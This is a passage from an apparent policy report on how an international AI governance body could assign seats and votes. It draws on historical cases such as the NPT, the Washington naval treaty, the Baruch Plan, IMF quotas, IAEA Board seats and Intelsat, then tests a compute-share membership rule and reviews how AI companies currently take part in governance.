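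The two ranks have different duties. Under Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA), nuclear-weapon states may not transfer these weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other members promise never to seek nuclear weapons and must accept inspections of their nuclear activities, but they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy (Gibbons, 2021). According to *Is the NPT unraveling?*, a study of statements at the treaty's review conferences, the drafters added a promise by the five nuclear-weapon states to pursue disarmament because few people thought the other members would otherwise abstain indefinitely.

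The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so no other state could gain that rank by growing stronger. Changing the date would require an amendment, which any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block.

India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, arguing that it discriminated between states and bound only the weaker ones. But India's interest in a bomb predated the treaty. It had lost a border war with China in 1962, and after China's first nuclear test in 1964, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri let scientists study nuclear explosions for what he called peaceful purposes. In 1967 Indian envoys asked the nuclear powers for protection against a Chinese nuclear attack and received nothing they considered adequate.

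On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and described the test as peaceful. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, and India had promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. Suppliers concluded that their own exports were the weak point. Seven governments began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on export rules, and the group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. One of the seven was France, which could help set rules for India because it was a nuclear exporter, even though it did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

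From 1992 the group required customers outside the five to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, which India would not do. This left India short of uranium, and by 2008 its reactors were running at roughly half their capacity. But the restrictions did not stop its weapons programme. India tested five more devices in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks.

The United States then changed its mind, largely because it wanted India as a partner while China grew. In September 2008, at Washington's urging, the suppliers gave India a waiver that let it buy reactors and fuel without joining the treaty. In return, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection and to continue its pause in nuclear testing. The treaty still did not recognize India as a nuclear-weapon state. When India applied to join the suppliers' group in 2016, China's objection was enough to keep it out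 because the group decides by consensus.

China's bomb and the lack of a security guarantee explain India's interest in nuclear weapons better than resentment over its lower rank in the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Japan and West Germany also disliked the lower rank and delayed ratification until the mid-1970s, but they had American protection and eventually accepted it. The treaty's cut-off, which recognized only states that had tested before 1967 as nuclear powers, had a clearer effect after India's 1974 test, because India could then join only by giving up the nuclear weapons capability it had built. A growing nuclear power stayed outside the main inspection system for more than three decades, and the eventual remedy was an exception for India alone, backed by the United States.

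The fixed date also did some good, because no state could earn a higher rank by testing a weapon. Admitting India at that rank in 1968 would not have rewarded a test, since India had not yet carried one out. But it would have given Pakistan even less reason to sign, and Japan and West Germany could have asked why they ranked below a poorer country. The 2008 waiver weakened the fixed date's protection a little, because it gave India much of the same trade as states that had given up the bomb and accepted full inspections, though India had done neither.

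AI proposals can borrow from the treaty without copying its cutoff date. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, which is modelled on the treaty, a state left out at first could qualify later by regulating its developers.

### Did the treaty slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

Knox and Squassoni (2021) count 57 members of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty at the end of 1970 and 191 half a century later, while only nine countries have nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that only North Korea has withdrawn and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But North Korea built up nuclear expertise and facilities as a member before announcing its withdrawal in 2003 and testing a weapon in 2006.

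These figures do not show that the treaty caused the restraint. If 20 of 100 states wanted a bomb and the other 80 joined a treaty with no power over anyone, no member would build a bomb and some outsiders would. The treaty would appear to work perfectly despite having no effect.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes how researchers have tried to address this problem. Of 13 statistical studies, six found that treaty membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. All of them rely on few cases and on secret programmes with uncertain starting dates, so reclassifying a handful of events can change a result.

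In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to measure the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They used each state's circumstances to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then matched years in which a country was a member with years in which a similar country was not. The estimated chance of seeking nuclear weapons was 6.65% a year for non-members and 1.14% for members.

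Matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to hide the evidence, so two states that look alike in the data may differ in whether they want one. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS considers theirs the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can settle the question, since governments chose whether to join the treaty and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

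For founders of an AI body, the estimate is good evidence that a lower rank can restrain the states that accept it. It is much weaker evidence about whether the ranking was wise, because Fuhrmann and Lupu compare the treaty's members only with non-members, and there is no second treaty with a later cutoff date or a way to move up. Along with the lower rank, members also got access to nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours were under inspection.

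### Japan and the naval ratios

Japan accepted a lower rank and later rejected it. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that none of them could easily afford. At a conference in Washington, they and two smaller naval powers agreed to stop. The treaty of 6 February 1922 limited each country's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers).

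| Country | Limit on capital ships (tons) | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

Japanese naval officers had wanted a fleet 70% the size of the American one. They believed that a fleet crossing an ocean to attack needed to be at least one and a half times as strong as the defender. At 70%, the American advantage would be 10 / 7, or about 1.43, which was not quite enough. At 60%, it would be 10 / 6, or about 1.67. The difference in tonnage was 52,500, equal to one and a half ships of the largest size the treaty allowed, but the officers believed it decided whether Japan could defend itself.

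Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, accepted 60% in return for a promise that the United States and Britain would build no new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. American negotiators could be patient because codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew it would settle for 60%. Katō also thought Japan could not win a building race against a much richer country. The ratio was generous relative to Japan's economy, which was far smaller than 60% of America's.

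A faction in the Japanese navy never accepted the lower limits that the Washington treaty set for Japan. In 1930 a second treaty, signed in London, extended limits to smaller warships and gave Japan close to 70% of the American total in those classes, with equality in submarines. Even so, the naval staff accused the government of overriding the military, and a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who later died of his wounds. After the other powers refused its demand for equal limits, Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934 that it was leaving the Washington treaty. The restrictions ended on 31 December 1936.

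Other causes of the war in the Pacific were at least as important as the insult of the naval ratio. The Depression ruined Japanese farmers and exporters, and the army seized Manchuria in 1931 without the cabinet's approval. The United States had barred Japanese immigration in 1924, which offended even people who did not care about the size of the navy. Japan would probably still have invaded China if it had been allowed a 70% ratio. But the ratio gave the hardliners a number that any newspaper reader could understand, and a grievance that united them against colleagues who preferred to cooperate.

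The treaty stopped a battleship race for about 14 years. This helped Japan, which had been spending roughly a third of its national budget on the navy and would have lost the race. Equal limits would have put Britain and the United States at a disadvantage, because they had to protect several oceans while Japan could concentrate its fleet in one. Leaving the treaty did not give Japan equality either, because in 1940 Congress approved an expansion of the American navy that Japanese shipyards could not match.

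Because the treaty had an end date, Japan could leave lawfully and its rivals had two years' warning. The limits also needed little inspection, since nobody can hide a battleship for long. An AI agreement that fixed national shares of computing power would rank countries just as visibly, but they would be much less sure that their rivals were complying.

### The Baruch Plan

Unlike Japan, the Soviet Union in 1946 had to decide whether to give up atomic weapons before it had any, while the United States kept its stock for the time being. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied this episode in *International Control of Powerful Technology* for lessons about governing AI and other powerful technologies.

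In March 1946 a group of American experts, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The authority would spread its reactors and other plants among countries, so that if the system collapsed no state would be left far behind. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

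The financier Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman had appointed to present the plan at the UN, made it harsher. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto, and a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The United States would not have to reveal anything comparable at that stage, so it could learn what it wanted and then withdraw. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that Moscow's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to commit itself.

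Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons, destroying all existing bombs within three months, and keeping the veto. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

In the sequential admission model, willing states begin and reluctant ones follow. The founders reversed this order by asking the most reluctant state, without which the plan could not work, to make the first sacrifice.

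Zaidi and Dafoe still do not think that a fairer draft would have succeeded, because they believe several causes would each have been enough to make it fail. Stalin had committed himself to a bomb after Hiroshima and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet plants to attack. On the American side, many officials saw the bomb as their answer to the larger Soviet army and felt no urgency about an arms race. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, had guessed in May 1945 that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949. Two of the government's scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that others could catch up within four years.

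The lower rank offered to the Soviet Union therefore cannot explain its decision to build a bomb. The terms did give the Soviets a respectable reason to refuse, and the Americans could then blame them for the plan's failure. Baruch also had reasons for caution. Soviet spies had already penetrated the wartime project, and historians think Stalin saw scientific exchange mainly as a way to extract secrets. If the United States had surrendered its bombs first and the agreement had then collapsed, it could have been left without nuclear weapons against a larger Soviet army.

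The comparison with AI is loose, and Zaidi and Dafoe list many of its weaknesses. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. Nuclear tests are easier to detect than AI training, and AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to focus attention on its dangers. In 2021 they also thought AI had lower barriers to entry, which is now much truer of older models than of frontier ones. Some differences favour agreement, since Zaidi and Dafoe judge that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did. But the problem of stages applies to AI with little change. Any deal in which China opened its data centres first, while American developers kept training, would look to China much as Baruch's survey looked to the Soviet Union.

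### Britain is shut out

Britain's case is stranger because the United States excluded an ally that had helped build the weapon. British scientists started the first serious bomb programme of the war. Britain then paused it and joined the American project as a junior partner, sending its experts and relying on wartime agreements between Churchill and Roosevelt. One agreement was so secret that Truman did not know of it when he took office, and he later ignored it.

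On 1 August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act. It prohibited sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country, including Britain. Most members of Congress did not know what Roosevelt had promised Britain, and news of a Soviet spy ring that included a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had made them more anxious about secrets.

In October 1946 Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told a committee of ministers that Britain needed its own bomb, and by one official's account he wanted a Union Jack on it. In January 1947 a smaller committee formally decided to build one. Britain tested its first device off Australia in October 1952, six years after the Act.

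The British programme predated the Act. Zaidi and Dafoe date its revival to the bombing of Hiroshima, a year before Truman signed, and the government approved a research centre in late 1945. British leaders wanted a weapon that would protect them if American troops went home, and they thought a great power should have one. The Act prevented Britain from relying on joint work and made it repeat research that its own scientists had helped to do. It is unclear whether, with continued access, Britain would have built a bomb sooner and at lower cost or settled for a share of American ones.

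Secrecy had some security benefit. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, had passed details of the bomb to Moscow during the war, and he kept working at the British atomic research centre until his arrest in 1950. The McMahon Act came too late to protect what he had already passed on, but it kept later American designs out of an organisation where a Soviet agent held a senior post. Founders of an AI network who hesitate to share methods for testing dangerous capabilities have the same worry about leaks through their partners.

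Congress relaxed the law in 1954 and again in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. The 1958 amendment allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" toward their own. Although Washington wanted fewer nuclear states, under this rule it cooperated most with Britain, which had gone ahead without American help. France, which was building a bomb in the same years, noticed this.

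### Votes at the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund lends to governments that cannot pay their foreign debts. Each member has a quota, which sets how much money it contributes, and most of its votes depend on the quota. Since 2008 the Fund has used this formula as a guide to what each quota should be:

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

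Each term is the country's share of the world total. Openness measures trade and other payments across borders, and variability measures how much the country's receipts from them fluctuate. The exponent slightly reduces the largest shares. Whatever the formula gives, quotas change only if members with 85% of the votes agree, so the United States, with over 16%, can block any change alone.

In 2010 China produced about 9% of the world's output at market exchange rates but had under 4% of the votes at the International Monetary Fund. That December the Fund's governors approved a reform that doubled total quotas and raised China's share, aiming to put it into effect by October 2012. The US administration had helped negotiate the reform, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and it took effect in January 2016.

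| Country | Votes before the reform | Votes after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.7% | 16.5% |
| Japan | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| China | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Germany | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Britain | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| India | 2.3% | 2.6% |

While the Fund's reform was delayed, China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Xi Jinping proposed it in October 2013, a year after the missed deadline. Washington urged its allies to stay out, but Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join, and Germany, France, Italy, Australia and South Korea soon followed. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members, ten days before the reform took effect. Its largest decisions need 75% of the votes and China has about 26%, so China can veto them, as the United States can veto major decisions at the Fund.

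Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, said in 2015 that Congress had pushed China to create the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank by refusing to pass the IMF voting reform. The dates fit his account, and Chinese officials had complained about the delay for years.

There are good reasons to doubt that Congress's delay in approving reform of the International Monetary Fund was the main reason China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. A Chinese research institute had suggested such a bank in 2009, before the Fund's governors agreed on the reform. The Fund also doesn't finance roads and power stations. The World Bank and the Asian Development Bank do, and Japan and the United States each had more than twice China's votes in the latter. Even with a fair share of the Fund, China would still have had nearly $4 trillion in foreign reserves to invest and construction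 companies looking for work abroad. Xi Jinping announced the bank in the same weeks as the foreign infrastructure programme now known as the Belt and Road.

The reserve pool that China, Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa agreed to create in 2014 was a closer rival to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), since it would also lend to countries short of foreign currency. Yet members could draw only 30% of their allowance without an IMF programme. They were unhappy with their voting power in the IMF but still trusted it to judge borrowers.

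The delay in reform probably did more to help China recruit members for the new bank than to prompt its decision to found it. A government that has spent years failing to deliver a modest reform of the old bank will find it hard to persuade its allies that a new one is unnecessary. Without the delay, the new bank would still have existed, but perhaps with fewer European members.

The delay did little to protect US voting power, since the reform would have reduced the US share by only 0.2 percentage points and left its veto intact. Congress did use its hold on the reform to get the Fund to scrap a rule that had allowed very large loans to countries with doubtful debts, such as Greece in 2010. Meanwhile, the Fund kept borrowing from the countries waiting for more votes. China pledged $43 billion in 2012, on the understanding that the promised votes would follow.

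So far the new bank has done limited harm to the old ones. It has financed many projects jointly with the World Bank, and its European members pressed for similar lending standards. But the original complaint has returned. In December 2023 the Fund's governors agreed to raise every quota by half, which left each country's share unchanged, although the Fund's own formula would give China more than twice its present share.

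## How can membership rules keep up with shifts in power?

China's votes at the International Monetary Fund lag behind its economy because the Fund's formula is only a guide and members must agree to every change. Power in AI will probably shift faster than shares of the world economy, so the founders of an AI body need to decide in advance how to reassign seats and votes. Five international bodies have adjusted to shifts in power in different ways, some much more smoothly than others.

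### Designated and elected seats at the nuclear agency

The IAEA's Board has 35 seats. The outgoing Board designates 13 members each year for their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms. The designated members are the ten most advanced states in the world, plus the most advanced state in any geographical area that has none of the ten. In 1957 a similar rule seated Brazil, India and South Africa, none of which had a nuclear power station. A regional leader could therefore gain a designated seat while it was still weak by world standards.

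When China joined the agency in 1984, the Board unanimously backed a new designated seat for it without discussion, according to Mayhew's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026). China sat on the Board from that year, although the formal amendment took effect only in December 1989. There was probably no argument because nobody had to give up a seat.

Members have found it much harder to agree on which other states are "advanced", because the agency's statute does not define the word. In 1982 Spain proposed giving designated seats to the states with the most nuclear generating capacity, based on figures the agency had verified, and letting the Board grow with the membership. Spain estimated that 20 states would qualify in 1983 and 23 by 1987. Chile later objected that Latin America's share of seats would fall, and the Soviet Union saw no reason for such a radical change. In 1988 a working group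 compared six measures, including population, nuclear power, uranium production and financial contributions, and concluded that no single measure was enough. In the 1990s an expert group broadly agreed on a list of criteria but could not agree on how much weight to give each.

The outgoing Board thus still chooses the designated members by judgement. In 2015 Iran complained that certain advanced states had a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership".

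The number of elected seats has not changed since 1973. In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board to 43, but two-thirds of the agency's members must accept it first. Mayhew counts 68 of the 120 needed acceptances by 2025. Acceptances have risen by about one a year since 2017, while the number needed rose by about 1.3 a year between 2007 and 2025 because new states joined. If both trends continued, the amendment would never take effect.

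Twelve IAEA members cannot stand for election to its Board because they belong to none of the eight regional groups, whose members can refuse newcomers. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, spent about three decades outside every group before the Far East group admitted it in 2025.

### How South Africa lost its seat

South Africa had a strong technical claim to the designated seat for Africa because it mined uranium and had the continent's most advanced nuclear programme. But its government enforced apartheid, and most other members did not accept that it could speak for Africa. In September 1976 the General Conference asked the Board to reconsider South Africa's designation. The resolution, *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (IAEA, 1976), noted that South Africa had no nuclear cooperation with the rest of the continent.

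The Board designated Egypt instead of South Africa in 1977. IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1978) shows Zaire's delegate welcoming the change and Senegal winning the elected seat that Egypt had left. South Africa was still more advanced in nuclear technology. It was enriching uranium and had ordered two power reactors, while Egypt had one small research reactor. The Board had in effect added a condition about conduct that the statute did not contain.

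IAEA members went further at their New Delhi conference in December 1979, when they rejected the South African delegate's credentials. The IAEA's *Two Hundred and Eleventh Plenary Meeting* (1979) covers the debate. South Africa could not take part, but it remained a member because the statute has no procedure for expulsion.

During these years South Africa was secretly building nuclear weapons, and it had six by the end of the 1980s. The programme began before 1977, so losing the seat did not cause it, but there is no sign that the penalty slowed it. South Africa dismantled the weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It returned to the Board after apartheid ended. Its foreign ministry, DIRCO, says in *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* that the country holds Africa's only designated seat because of its advanced nuclear infrastructure.

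The seat can also become an argument for building reactors. An article on the Africa Energy Portal warns that South Africa could lose its place to Egypt, which has signed a contract for 4,800 megawatts of nuclear power.

### Research as the price of a vote in Antarctica

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and they have a permanent say in how members manage the continent. A state that joins later gets a say only while it carries out "substantial scientific research activity" there, for example by setting up a station or sending an expedition. States with a say decide by consensus, so each new one gains a veto.

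No newcomer qualified until Poland in 1977. India and Brazil followed on the same day in September 1983. India had sent its first expedition less than two years earlier and had joined the treaty only the month before. Brazil had been a party since 1975 but had sent its first expedition only the previous summer. Neither had a year-round station yet, so the existing members interpreted "substantial" generously.

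The Antarctic Treaty's early members had reasons to be generous. They had begun negotiating rules for mining in Antarctica in 1982, and Malaysia was campaigning for the UN to take over responsibility for the continent. India had tried to put Antarctica on the UN's agenda in the 1950s and could have led the critics, but once admitted it defended the treaty. China gained a veto in 1985. The early members had given vetoes to three developing countries before any of them was a major polar power, and the treaty survived the challenge at the UN.

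The research test works better for admitting states than for removing them. The treaty's wording suggests that a later member should lose its say if it stops doing research, but no member ever has. Admission has also become more political. In 2024 the members could not agree to give a say to either Canada, which has a long record of polar science, or Belarus. The test has affected where states do research, too. Many newcomers put their stations on King George Island, one of the easiest places to reach, and some of their work overlaps.

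### Votes that followed use at Intelsat

Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a shared system of communications satellites. The United States had most of the technology and, through a company called Comsat, took 61% of the ownership and votes. The founding agreements were explicitly temporary and guaranteed the United States just over half of the votes until members negotiated permanent agreements.

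Intelsat's permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, tied each member's ownership to its share of satellite traffic and updated the figures every year. Votes on the governing board followed ownership, but no member could have more than 40%. As telephone traffic grew faster elsewhere, the American share dropped to about a quarter by the early 1980s and about a fifth by the late 1990s. Congress didn't have to approve each reduction, as it did with the International Monetary Fund's reform.

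Members had little reason to exaggerate their use, because a larger share also meant paying more of the capital. Use was measured from the organisation's own billing records, so the figures were hard to dispute. Countries with little traffic had few votes, but groups of them from one region could choose a board member to represent them.

This arrangement didn't satisfy the Soviet Union, which stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 founded a rival, Intersputnik, in which every member had one vote. The Soviet Union joined Intelsat only in 1991, ten years before the members turned it into a private company.

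### Later deadlines and half the committee

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 asked all countries to give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person got ten extra years. China and India, which expected to use far more as they grew richer, still held back from joining because the substitutes were expensive.

In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay the extra costs. It started with $160 million for three years, plus up to $80 million more if large developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries ended nearly all production of the main chemicals by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010.

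Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the fund's committee. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. Neither donors nor recipients can therefore set conditions or spend the money without support from the other group.

The arrangement's weakness is that a country can keep developing-country status after the conditions that justified it have gone. China is now the world's second-largest economy but still counts as a developing country under the protocol. A 2016 amendment did give China an earlier deadline than India for cutting a newer group of chemicals. But when the US Senate approved that amendment in 2022, it also told the State Department to propose ending China's developing-country status. Founders who offer a weak state easier terms should say at the start what would end those terms.

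### A few members and many followers

G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. Trager, who uses it as a model for his AI stability organisation, says that it has grown from 16 members to 40 and that about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. Roughly 160 of them therefore have no vote on the rules they have promised to follow. Most of these belong to one of nine regional bodies, which send representatives to the task force's meetings and evaluate their own members.

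A candidate for full membership of the Financial Action Task Force must matter to the world's financial system and pass an evaluation. Members can still end up on its list of countries with weak controls, as Turkey did in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. The founders of an AI body could agree that they too can be listed if their controls are weak.

The other members of the Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia in February 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia lost its part in decisions but must still pay its dues and apply the group's standards.

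Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, argues that AI governance should copy that system because a wide coalition makes evasion costly. She chaired the task force's risk group, so she is judging her own work, though she admits it is far from perfect. Much of the system's power comes from banks, which avoid listed countries because they fear fines and losing access to dollars. An AI body would need companies, such as cloud providers and chip makers, that fear similar penalties.

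### What an AI body could borrow

An AI body with a broad assembly and a small council should assign every member to an electoral group on the first day, so that none ends up in Kazakhstan's position. For decisions about money, it could copy the ozone fund's voting rule. With seven strong states and seven weak ones voting, a decision would need ten of the 14 votes, including at least four from each side, so neither Kenya nor the United States could block it alone. The United States would be less likely to accept this voting rule for regulations on its own developers.

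Under a rule like Antarctica's, a weak state that will never train a frontier model could earn a seat by running an institute that tests models well and publishes useful results. Outside experts should judge the work, because existing members might reject a good applicant for political reasons.

Intelsat's shares kept up with shifts in power because its agreements contained a formula for adjusting them, which members only had to apply. The IAEA's elected seats did not keep up, because every change to the Board's size needs a treaty amendment. An AI body's founders could put a formula for seats in the founding text and let the staff apply it each year. A state whose power grew would then get a larger role without a dispute, so the body would depend less on the penalties for leaving described earlier.

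The membership formula will become outdated, so members need a fixed date for revising it. If members of the Monetary Fund fail to agree on a revision, the old votes continue, which favours states that have too many. An AI body could instead let reserved seats expire after ten years unless two-thirds of the members renewed them. The United States and China might reject this rule, but the founders could offer them a longer first term.

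Members should be able to suspend a state's vote without ending its duties, as the Financial Action Task Force did with Russia. If an AI body stopped inspecting the states it suspended, the punishment would free them from oversight. The founders should also write down the grounds for suspension, because a strong group of members could otherwise use it against rivals.

The Montreal Protocol discourages states from leaving in two ways. Its fund pays for projects one at a time, so a state that left would lose future money, and the protocol restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members. As a country grows richer, the money matters less to it, but access to markets matters at least as much as before. An AI body could attract weak states with training and subsidised computing, but to keep them once they grew richer, it would need to restrict trade in chips or AI services with non-members.

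### Testing a seat triggered by computing power

Suppose an AI body gave a council seat to any state with at least 2% of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and 10% is in China. The other 18% could support at most nine more seats, or 18 with a 1% threshold. The rule would probably admit some middle powers and countries that host large data centres, but not Kenya.

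The founders would have to decide what to count, and each measure invites a different kind of gaming.

| Measure | Who gains | How a state could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity located in the country | Hosts such as the United Arab Emirates | Attract foreign data centres with cheap power |
| Capacity owned by its companies | The United States | Persuade companies to move their headquarters |
| Largest training run by a home developer | The United States and China | Pay for one large run with little practical use |
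| Capacity that inspectors have verified | States that open their data centres | Show inspectors old or idle chips |

Basing membership on where chips are located suits an inspection body, because the host government can admit inspectors. Basing it on chip ownership or training runs would suit a body that made rules for developers. Verified capacity is the hardest to fake, because hidden chips wouldn't count toward a state's membership. It would also settle an argument Egypt raised in 1956, when it said countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should prove it. But verification requires inspectors, which a new body won't have, so the founders would have to begin with estimates.

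Those estimates are rough. Epoch AI's highest figure for the chips smuggled into China is more than five times its lowest. China would pass a 2% test even if its true share were only half the estimate, but for a state near the threshold, an error of one percentage point would decide whether it passes.

States may also want to understate their capacity. If a seat came with inspections or higher dues, a government could declare 1.9% to stay below the threshold. The body should therefore apply these duties to every state above the threshold, whether or not it takes its seat. Intelsat's method of charging members by their share would discourage exaggeration but reward states for hiding capacity.

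A threshold fixed in absolute terms would soon be useless. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled about every nine months. At that rate, over a five-year review cycle like the Monetary Fund's, performance would grow by a factor of:

2^(60 / 9) ≈ 102

A membership threshold set at the level of the world's best machine at one review would be about 1% of the best machine's level at the next. Many states might have qualified by then, so a seat would no longer show that a state was a leader.

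A threshold based on shares avoids this problem but can give members a reason to keep building capacity. If the world's total capacity doubled every year, a state with 3% would have to double its own capacity every year to keep its share. If it built nothing, it would have 1.5% a year later and fall below the line. This is an awkward incentive for a safety body to create, though building would usually cost far more than one council seat is worth.

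The United States and China lead the ranking by a wide margin in both the older and the newer estimates. The places below them are much less secure, because one large project can change them. xAI said in 2024 that it had built a data centre with 100,000 chips in 122 days, whereas a nuclear power station takes years to build and everyone can see it being built. If counts took place every five years, a state that qualified just after one would wait almost five years for its seat. Annual counts would cut the wait to one year at most.

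With annual counts, states could repeatedly gain and lose seats. The body could average each state's figures over two years, admit a state when its average rises above 2%, and remove it only when its average falls below 1%. A state that jumped from zero to 3% and stayed there would average 1.5% in the first year and qualify in the second. A member that slipped from 2.5% to 1.5% would keep its seat.

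Even an annual count would be too slow to track changes in the models. Chinese developers are close enough behind American ones that one of them could match the current American frontier between two counts. That delay is acceptable for allocating seats but not for safety rules, so the body would need a faster way to decide which models to test.

The trigger would also miss the Netherlands, despite ASML's chipmaking machines. In 1988, the IAEA's working group similarly found that none of its six measures of nuclear technology worked alone. An AI body could give a seat to any state that passed at least one of several tests, so members wouldn't have to agree on how to weight them. The Netherlands could qualify through its chipmaking chokepoint and Kenya through its testing institute, while elected seats would remain for states that passed none.

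## Should companies be members, including small ones?

Most of the seats discussed so far belong to governments, but companies build and run the models that an oversight body would watch. Companies already take part in AI governance, sometimes as guests of governments and sometimes through bodies they founded. Small developers are in a weak position in most of these arrangements.

### Where companies already take part

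In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that shares safety practices for the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum's *Publications* page, which lists its news and reports up to the summer of 2026, includes no announcement of a new member since then.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three admission criteria. An applicant must prove that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a safety record, which includes publishing guidelines for managing risks and showing that its reviews can delay or stop a release. It must also promise to take part in the Forum's safety work and help fund it for at least three years. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), each of the six members has one seat on the board, and revenue was $3 million in the 2025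 financial year. If the six paid equal shares, each would owe about $500,000 a year, which is a small sum for Google but a lot for a start-up.

A more varied group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four later. They promised to publish a safety framework, to state what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. All six Forum members signed, as did Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu of China, and two Emirati organisations, G42 and the institute that built Falcon.

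The Seoul commitments carry no penalty for companies that break them. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them Seoul signatories. Naver and G42 were among the twelve, but none of the three Chinese signatories was. So some developers outside the leading group were willing to publish a framework even without a seat in the Forum.

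Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, they agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a follow-up meeting in December they set deadlines to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and have the board committees meet by the end of January 2027.

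Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the September meeting, but neither company signed. Both companies belong to the Forum, while xAI and Nvidia do not. Only four companies are in both groups, so even the largest American developers have no single body that represents them all.

Governments have also invited executives to their own meetings. At the 2026 G7 summit, France brought leaders from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta, Mistral and several start-ups to a working lunch with the heads of government. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented, but the next host can leave the start-ups out.

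The AI for Good Global Commission, launched in July 2026 by the ITU, President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and the chief executive of Salesforce, is meant to last longer. Its roughly 44 members include leaders of weak states such as Togo and Namibia and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Cohere is the only company Tanner and colleagues name that is based outside the United States. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline, so its members have little occasion to debate how to supervise frontier models.

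### How labour and telecommunications bodies seat companies

The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, gives business a real vote. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to its annual conference, and each of the four votes individually. Adopting a labour convention takes two-thirds of the votes. Suppose that everyone votes, every employer opposes a convention and every worker supports it. If g is the share of government delegates in favour, the convention passes when:

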